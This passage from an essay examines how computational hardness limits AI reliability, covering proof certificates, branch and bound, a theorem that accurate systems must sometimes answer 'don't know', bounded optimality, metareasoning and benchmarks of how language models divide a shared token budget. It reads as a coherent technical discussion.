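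The direction of the error also matters. The cautious guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed searches for a plausible theory under which an action is dangerous. If it searches too well and finds a theory that looks plausible only because of an estimation error, it will block a harmless action, which is much less serious than approving a dangerous one.

### Which answers can be checked

A heuristic's answer can be reliable even if the heuristic isn't, as long as someone can check it. If a planning model is known and each action has one certain result, a simple program can check a plan by simulating its actions and confirming that they reach the goal. This works whether the plan came from A*, a language model or a guess. The check is fast unless the plan is enormous, like the solution to the row of 30 switches.

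Checking that no better plan exists is much harder. For the delivery robot, it requires a *lower bound*, a proof that no possible round is shorter than a certain length.

If the robot travels in straight lines, one kind of lower bound on the length of its round can be found with only a map and a ruler. Suppose a circle is drawn around each place so that no two circles overlap. Any round must go from the edge of every circle to its centre and out again, so it must be at least twice as long as all the radii put together. If the radii add up to 50 km, every round is at least 100 km long, and a heuristic that has found a round of 103 km is at most 3 per cent above the shortest possible length.

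*Branch and bound* improves such a bound by splitting the problem into cases. The planner might first consider rounds that go directly between the bakery and the school. If it can prove that all of these are at least 104 km long, it can discard them, since it already has a round of 103 km. If it can also prove that the remaining rounds are at least 101 km long, then no round is shorter than 101 km, and the gap shrinks to 2 km. The planner keeps splitting the remaining cases until every bound reaches 103 km or it finds a shorter round. If it runs out of time, it can still report the lowest bound among the open cases. Concorde works this way and gets its bounds from tours that may use fractions of legs.

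A bound for one instance can be much better than any approximation guarantee for the general problem. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee metric rounds at most 123/122 times the length of the shortest on every map, but a planner may still be able to prove that today's round is within 0.01 per cent of the shortest, as researchers did for the Swedish tour. This is a strong reply to premise 4 wherever such bounds are available. The heuristic needs no general guarantee when each answer comes with its own, and the owner knows which answers lack one. On some instances, however, the number of cases to check grows exponentially and the gap between the answer and the bound stays wide.

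SAT solvers can also prove that no solution exists. The solver records each clause it learns, and a separate program checks that each one follows from the earlier clauses. To do this, the checker assumes the new clause is false and works out the consequences. If they contradict an earlier clause, the new clause is correct. If the list ends with a contradiction, the formula has no solution. Even if the solver has bugs, a faulty proof won't pass as long as the much simpler checker is correct.

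These proofs can be huge. Dean and Naibo discuss the example of colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. A list of 7,824 colours proves the first claim, but the proof of the second took up about 200 terabytes. Theorists generally believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of any kind, because otherwise NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate.

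Dean and Naibo point out that finding a proof typically involves an unbounded search, whereas checking one doesn't. Lean relies on this difference in general mathematics. A single Lean proof can cover infinitely many instances, as LeanPlan's proofs do, so LeanPlan's plans need no separate lower bounds if the program runs A* correctly.

When an answer has no certificate, researchers can sometimes test a heuristic against an exact method on special instances. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) compares KataGo's moves with optimal ones in Go endgame puzzles whose structure lets another program calculate perfect play. Such tests can reveal errors that games against other imperfect players would miss. They don't certify KataGo's moves in an ordinary game, where nobody can calculate the right answer.

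### When an accurate system must answer "don't know"

A system that can't check an answer might avoid mistakes by declining to give one. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that this has an unavoidable cost. They use three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may always say "don't know" instead.
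- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, tests or anything else.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every instance for which a person has a provably correct solution.

According to one theorem, no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. In planning, any accurate and trusted system must answer "don't know" to some unsolvable problem, even though people who trust the system have a short proof that the problem is unsolvable.

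The proof adapts Turing's argument about the halting problem. Suppose a program *P* queries the system, *A*, about whether *P* will run forever. If *A* answers that it will, *P* stops immediately. Otherwise *P* runs forever. The answer "*P* runs forever" would therefore be wrong, so an accurate system never gives it. This means *P* does run forever, so *A* can't accurately answer that *P* stops either.

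This becomes a planning problem if the states are those of the computer running *P* and the only action carries out the next step. The goal is a state in which *P* has stopped. No plan reaches the goal, but *A* can't output that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for problems where a plan does exist, assuming *A* always gives an answer eventually.

People who trust *A* can solve the problem because of how the theorem defines trust. The reasoning above shows that if *A* is accurate, then *P* never stops, and nothing prevents *A* from proving this conditional statement too. People who trust *A* then assume it is accurate, and Panigrahy and Sharan count the result as a provably correct solution. If people trust *A* because it passed a thousand tests, the supposed proof is only as good as those tests. *A* can't use the same assumption to output the answer, because doing so would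 make the answer false.

The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, since failing one puzzle about itself disqualifies a system that does better than people at everything else. People have the same weakness. If Anna, who never says anything false, is asked "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", she can't truthfully say yes or no, so she has to stay silent. Her friend, who trusts her, can correctly say that she won't answer "no". A second machine that assumed *A* was accurate could likewise solve the problem about *P*. The theorem therefore distinguishes a reasoner from others who trust it, whether people or machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't aim to show that human reasoning is superior. They also point out that training a new version of *A* to handle *P* doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone can write another program about the new version.

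A version of the theorem with time limits is closer to practical computing. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that provably doesn't stop within *T* steps, but an accurate system must answer "don't know" about it unless the system itself runs for almost *T* steps. If *T* is 10^15, a system running at a billion steps a second would need more than eleven days to give an answer that people who trust the system can justify in a few lines. This result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

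Allowing some error doesn't remove the problem either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that give probabilities and only have to be within 0.25 of the true ones. If such a system always finishes its calculation, it must always abstain on at least one program that stops with probability at least 0.99.

None of this shows that heuristics are unreliable on ordinary problems. The difficult instances contain the system's own program, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that problems involving calls to the system itself may not be far-fetched once systems have general abilities. For example, an AI agent might ask a guardrail to check a plan that involves consulting that same guardrail. A guardrail that blocks whatever it can't clear would sometimes block a harmless plan of this kind, but it would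 remain safe. The theorem rules out a system that is never wrong and never abstains, whereas reliability in the sense of premise 4 allows both occasional errors and "don't know" answers.

### A check covers the model, not the world

A certificate shows that an answer is correct for the problem as written. Suppose a warehouse robot's plan depends on 200 facts, such as which doors are open and which shelves hold which parcels, and each fact in its model has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being true. A perfect checker confirms that the plan works in the model, but all 200 facts are true only about 82 per cent of the time, so the plan may fail in the warehouse nearly one time in five.

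Search can make such errors more harmful, for the same reason as in the optimiser's curse. If a map wrongly shows a road through a factory, a planner looking for the shortest route will use that road whenever it seems to shorten the trip, and a lower bound calculated from the same map will make the route look optimal. Leaving out a real road does less harm, because the planner only takes a slightly longer route. The gap between the model and the real problem is small in mathematics, where the formal statement is nearly the whole problem, but large in medicine and robotics, where the model leaves out most of the world.

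A robot can catch some errors by comparing what it sees after each action with what its model predicted, and planning again when they differ. This works well at a blocked road, where the robot can turn round, but badly for actions that can't be undone, such as giving a patient the wrong drug, because the robot discovers the mistake only after the harm is done.

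## Defining the goal as the best a limited machine can do

A designer can reject premise 1 of the hardness argument, the need for near-optimal answers, by changing what counts as optimal. Planning takes time and delay usually has drawbacks, so a machine can aim for the best balance between the quality of its plan and the time spent finding it.

Suppose the delivery robot's planner finds better plans the longer it runs, and each second of planning costs 4 points because customers are waiting.

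| Seconds of planning | Value of the best plan found | Cost of the time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 4 | 56 |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| 4 | 90 | 16 | 74 |
| 8 | 95 | 32 | 63 |

The robot should stop planning after 4 seconds. Continuing to 8 seconds would improve the plan by 5 points but lose another 16 to the delay. If the robot lost 6 points per second, it should stop after 2 seconds, and if it lost 1 point per second, it should continue to 8. The value of the best possible plan, whether 96 or 200 points, doesn't affect when the robot should stop if the planner would need a year to find that plan.

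### Satisficing, metareasoning, bounded optimality and resource rationality

Several theories build on this idea, and they differ in who makes the tradeoff and when. The oldest is *satisficing*, which Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, proposed in the 1950s. A satisficing agent searches until it finds an option that meets a preset *aspiration level*. With a level of 75, the robot takes the plan worth 80 after 2 seconds, but with a level of 85 it keeps searching until it finds the plan worth 90. The agent doesn't need to know how good the best plan is, but someone has to choose the level, and a level of 97 might leave the robot searching in its depot all day.

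In *rational metareasoning*, the agent itself decides what to compute. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberation. After 4 seconds, the value of planning for another 4 seconds is 5 − 16 = −11, so the robot acts. The table gives the expected improvement here, but a real planner has to estimate it.

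Under *bounded optimality*, the designer makes the choice instead of the agent, by looking for the program that will do best over the agent's whole life on a given machine. That program might do no metareasoning. If every morning's planning problem follows the table, a program that always stops after 4 seconds does as well as one that repeatedly checks whether to stop, and it saves the time spent checking.

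*Resource-rational analysis*, which Lieder and Griffiths set out in 2020, applies similar reasoning to people. To explain a mental habit, psychologists work out which heuristic would best balance results against effort, given the brain's limits, and then check whether people use it. The method is mainly used to explain existing minds rather than to set a target for building new ones, as bounded optimality does.

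### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave the formal definition in 1995. Let *M* be a machine, *L*(*M*) the set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the expected utility of everything that happens when *M* runs program *l* in an environment drawn from **E**. The bounded-optimal program is

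*l*(opt) = arg max(*l* in *L*(*M*)) *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**).

The formula needs no separate term to penalise time spent thinking, because *V* already falls if a program deliberates so long that the situation changes before it acts. The classical ideal of perfect rationality instead maximises over all possible ways of responding to observations, including those that no program could compute in time. In tournament chess, a program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find a perfect move, but its clock would run out first. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters, and any such program is bounded-optimal even if it often misses the best move.

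Premise 1 is therefore false for this goal. An intractable problem is hard for every program, so the standard drops to what some program can achieve. But the guarantee is then only relative to other programs, and the best program for a small machine may still play bad chess. Similarly, a bounded-optimal version of the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose might miss the one theory that predicts a disaster, so proving that no other program would do better wouldn't make it safe.

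Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for very simple agents. Each agent has several decision procedures, each with a known running time *t* and a known quality *q*. If each second of running time lowers the result's value by *c*, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*, as calculated in the table. If there is a known deadline, it runs the highest-quality procedure that will finish in time.

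An unpredictable deadline makes it worthwhile to run several procedures in turn. Suppose the robot's four plans come from four separate procedures, waiting now costs nothing, and a customer will demand an answer at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. The best single procedure is the 2-second one, which finishes in time with probability 0.8, for an expected value of 64. Running the 1-second, 2-second and 4-second procedures in that order gives an expected value of 60 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.3 = 71. Russell and Subramanian tested this idea on a simulated mail sorter, which must read each address before the next letter arrives. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

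### Allowing a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a program loses the title if a rival saves one instruction. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker property that ignores constant factors, as complexity theory does. A program *l* is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every program *l*′ and every *n* > *n*₀,

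*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**).

Here *V*\* is the lowest value the program gets in any environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the machine *M* made *k* times faster. So once the environments are complex enough, the program's worst result on *kM* is at least as good as any other program's worst result on *M*.

The extra speed lets one program replace many specialised ones. Suppose a designer knows the best program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, but not which deadline the robot will face. The robot can run these programs one after another. If the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, the robot needs to finish the 8-second program, whose answer is at least as good as that of any program designed for 5. Running the programs for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds takes 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast, so the robot finishes in time.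 Four times the speed is enough for any deadline of a second or more. If there is no deadline but delay gradually makes an answer less valuable, the program also needs a rule for when to stop, and Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, much as Simon would.

The weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, is more attractive for hard problems. In an exhaustive search with 30 options at each step, a machine four times as fast looks less than half a step further ahead, so a program that wastes three quarters of its time loses very little depth. But the definition allows a speedup factor *k* of a trillion, so a proof that a program meets the standard is only useful if *k* is modest.

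### The regress objection

Metareasoning takes time too. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, considers a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At every moment the rover can keep planning or act on the plan it has. Lin models this choice as a Markov decision process whose states combine the states of the world and the planning program. Lin proves that solving this process takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to the end.

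The theorem doesn't help the rover, because working out whether to keep planning would take longer than finishing the plan. The rover might also have to run its planner to the end just to write the new problem down, which would leave it nothing to decide. It could limit the time it spends on metareasoning, but choosing that limit is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the same objection, that the search an agent does at the higher level should also count against its limited resources, and concludes that metareasoning isn't an adequate model of a limited agent.

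Lin stops the regress with a crude estimate in which the agent always assumes that its next step of thinking will be its last. If the delivery robot did this one second at a time, it would stop after 2 seconds, because a third second of thinking would lose 4 points without finding anything new. It would end with 72 points instead of 74. The loss would be larger if big improvements came after long stretches without any, but Lin reports that the method performed well in experiments, especially where good timing mattered most.

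Allocating computation can be hard even with perfect forecasts of how much each computation will help. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a newspaper company that plans delivery routes in three cities overnight and knows exactly how much each extra hour of planning would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4 units. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general problem is NP-complete by a reduction from knapsack.

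This result is weaker than it sounds. If the company divides the night into 300 minutes, a computer can find the best allocation almost instantly by building a table of the best savings for each number of cities and minutes. The problem is also easy if each extra hour saves less than the one before. Conitzer and Sandholm reply that returns usually diminish, but not throughout. A route planner may find no savings while it sets up, or it may get stuck and then improve again when it tries another kind of change to the route.

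Uncertainty makes the choice harder. In another of their examples, a robot can dig at one of three sites or stay put, which is worth 1. Site A has a one-in-eight chance of holding gold worth 5. Site B has a one-in-two chance of holding silver worth 3, and site C has the same chance of holding copper worth 2. The robot has time for two tests and should test B first. If it finds silver, it should test A next, because finding copper at C couldn't change its decision. Otherwise it should test C. This policy is worth about 2.3, compared with 1.5 for digging at B without a test. With many options, choosing the first test is NP-hard, even if each option has at most one test with two possible results. If the agent can choose among tests that help it work out the state of the world, the problem is PSPACE-hard in general.

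A design that is meant to allocate its computation optimally is therefore open to the hardness argument again, with deciding what to compute as problem X. Lin's shortcut isn't meant to allocate computation optimally, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

### Finding the program in the first place

A bounded-optimal agent avoids the regress at run time because it just executes its program. The designer still has to find that program among an enormous number of candidates, and searching through programs also makes AIXItl impractical. Lieder and Griffiths give a similar answer for people, who in their view rarely have to search for a good way of deciding because evolution has already found one.

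Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this only moves the difficulty. They describe evolution's task as a computational problem. Each instance of the problem specifies the situations an organism meets, how it perceives them, the actions open to it, how good each action is in each situation, and a class of possible minds. The task is to find a mind in that class whose actions have at least a set average value across the situations and whose resource use stays within a set limit.

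Rich and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard whether the minds are resource-rational, choose from a toolbox of simple heuristics or consist entirely of specialised modules. The problem is easy for classical minds, which maximise expected utility, because the same short program works in every environment. It lists every action, calculates their values and takes the best. Evolution could find such a mind quickly, but the mind would then face an intractable problem whenever it had to act. They add that random mutation doesn't remove the difficulty of the NP-hard cases, because randomised search is subject to the same limits.

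*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2019) makes the related argument that one account of the norms of rationality may fail. On this account, people ought to use simple heuristics wherever these are accurate and take little effort, because people are able to use them.

The theorem by Rich and colleagues has the same gap as the Ingenia theorem, because it covers every environment that someone could write down. They come close to accepting this when they suggest that the world may be "friendly" to both cognition and evolution. The minimum value is also part of each instance. They set it low enough to include minds that are merely good enough, but NP-hardness doesn't show that a low minimum is hard to reach in any particular environment. The theorem does refute the idea that a mind must be easy to evolve because it is easy to run.

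One reply to the difficulty of design is that the agent can benefit many times from a single search by the designer. Suppose engineers use a million seconds of computing, at 4 points a second, to discover that the delivery robot should stop after 4 seconds instead of 8. Each decision gains 11 points, so about 364,000 decisions make up for the 4 million points used in the search. A thousand robots that each plan 100 times a day would make that many decisions in four days. Reuse can't make a search of 2^100 steps practical, though, since even a trillion uses would leave more than 10^18 steps for each.

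A more promising reply is that designers can improve a program step by step without finding the best one, as gradient descent does. Russell and Subramanian prove a version of this for their simple agents. If the agent learns procedures within ε of the best for each running time, and estimates their quality to within δ, the program it assembles is very likely to be within ε + 2δ of bounded-optimal. If ε is 1 point and δ is 0.5 points, the robot would very likely lose at most 2 points. The proof requires a class of procedures for which learning from examples reliably comes close to the best, and only some restricted classes are known to allow this. Russell and Subramanian also expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to reach with richer programs, which is partly why they argue for the asymptotic version.

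These replies work if bounded optimality is a standard for comparison or a direction for improvement, but they don't support a guarantee that a particular program is the best its machine can run. Such a guarantee requires proving that no other program the machine can run would do better. Russell and Subramanian could prove this only because their agents had a short list of procedures to choose from. For a general agent, premise 1 would also apply to the search for the best program.

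### What tractability demands of preferences

The theories so far take the agent's preferences as given and address how well it can satisfy them. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, the economist Modibo Camara (2021) asks which preferences an agent could act on consistently if all its choices had to be tractable.

Suppose a company must decide whether to insure each of 100 warehouses. If it evaluates each warehouse's outcome separately and adds up the results, it can make 100 separate decisions. If it cares about the combined loss, perhaps because a large enough loss would bankrupt it, the value of insuring one warehouse depends on which others it insures, and there are 2^100 combinations. Economists call making such decisions separately *choice bracketing*. Camara proves that if an agent's choices are both tractable and consistent with maximising expected utility, they look the same as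 some form of choice bracketing. His *research statement* gives an equivalent version of the result, that maximising expected utility is intractable unless the utility function has a strong kind of separability.

People do bracket their choices, considering them separately, and sometimes end up worse off. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two decisions together. Most chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, and chose a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together these choices give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 68 to 78 per cent of the subjects in its experiments as narrow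 bracketers, who consider each decision alone, and only 6 to 13 per cent as broad bracketers, who consider decisions together.

These experiments fit Camara's theory but are weak evidence for it. Two decisions with two options each have only four combinations, so intractability can't explain why people don't consider them together. People may be carrying over a habit that makes sense when there are hundreds of decisions.

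Camara's other main result is that an agent with an intractable objective can be objectively better off using a heuristic whose choices don't maximise any utility function than adopting a separable utility function and maximising that consistently. According to his related paper *High Dimensional Decision Theory*, for many intractable objectives no algorithm with consistent choices guarantees a fixed fraction of the best value, but some algorithm with inconsistent choices does, and it never does worse than the consistent one. Inconsistent choices by a limited machine therefore aren't proof of bad design, and insisting on consistency may lead to worse results.

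### Language models on a shared budget

A language model agent with several tasks now faces the newspaper company's problem, because it has to divide its computation among them. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each question showed its point value, and each exam had a single budget of *tokens*, the word fragments a model writes.

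The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short near the end. On 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the effort it received was −0.48. When the researchers assigned points at random, the correlation between points and effort was only 0.11. Telling the models to plan their time made them spread their effort more evenly, but didn't direct it towards the questions worth more points. Five of the seven models were fairly small and open, so the results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

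In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget shared across each set. They also ran each model on each problem separately with budgets of different sizes, and used the results to calculate how many problems it could have solved with the best division of the shared budget. The models' actual scores fell short of this figure in 71 of 72 comparisons and matched it in the other. With 80 per cent of its usual number of tokens and no tools, Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 2.52 of the six abstract reasoning problems, compared with 4.15 under the best division. With tools and 80 per cent of its usual actions, it solved 5.12, compared with a possible 5.34.

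The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the best division relies on knowing in advance how each problem will go. That division is also based on only five trial runs at each budget, so it tends to favour budgets that happened to do well, which is the optimiser's curse again. But computational hardness doesn't explain the gap. With six problems and a handful of possible budgets for each, a computer can quickly find the best division if it knows the chances of success. The models had difficulty predicting those chances and changing course when a problem went badly.

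When the researchers made three models try every problem once before returning to any, all three solved more programming problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 2.60 to 4.10. But the same rule lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics score from 4.48 to 4.04. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a quick attempt at a program produces informative test results, whereas a quick attempt at a proof may reveal little about whether more work would help.

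Training can also teach a model when computation is worthwhile. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, train models to predict how much reasoning a problem will take and to skip the problem if it isn't worth that much computation. They report higher scores when computation is tightly limited, with gains in mathematics of up to 417 per cent over the best alternative built on the same model.

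*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to use as little computation as possible while staying within an error rate set by the user. The system stops reasoning when the model is confident of its answer or when the problem looks unsolvable. In experiments, it kept to the chosen error rate and saved computation. Such a limit is closer to what premise 4 means by reliability than bounded optimality is, because it restricts how often the system fails instead of comparing it with other programs. But like any limit based on tests, it holds only while new questions resemble the ones tested.
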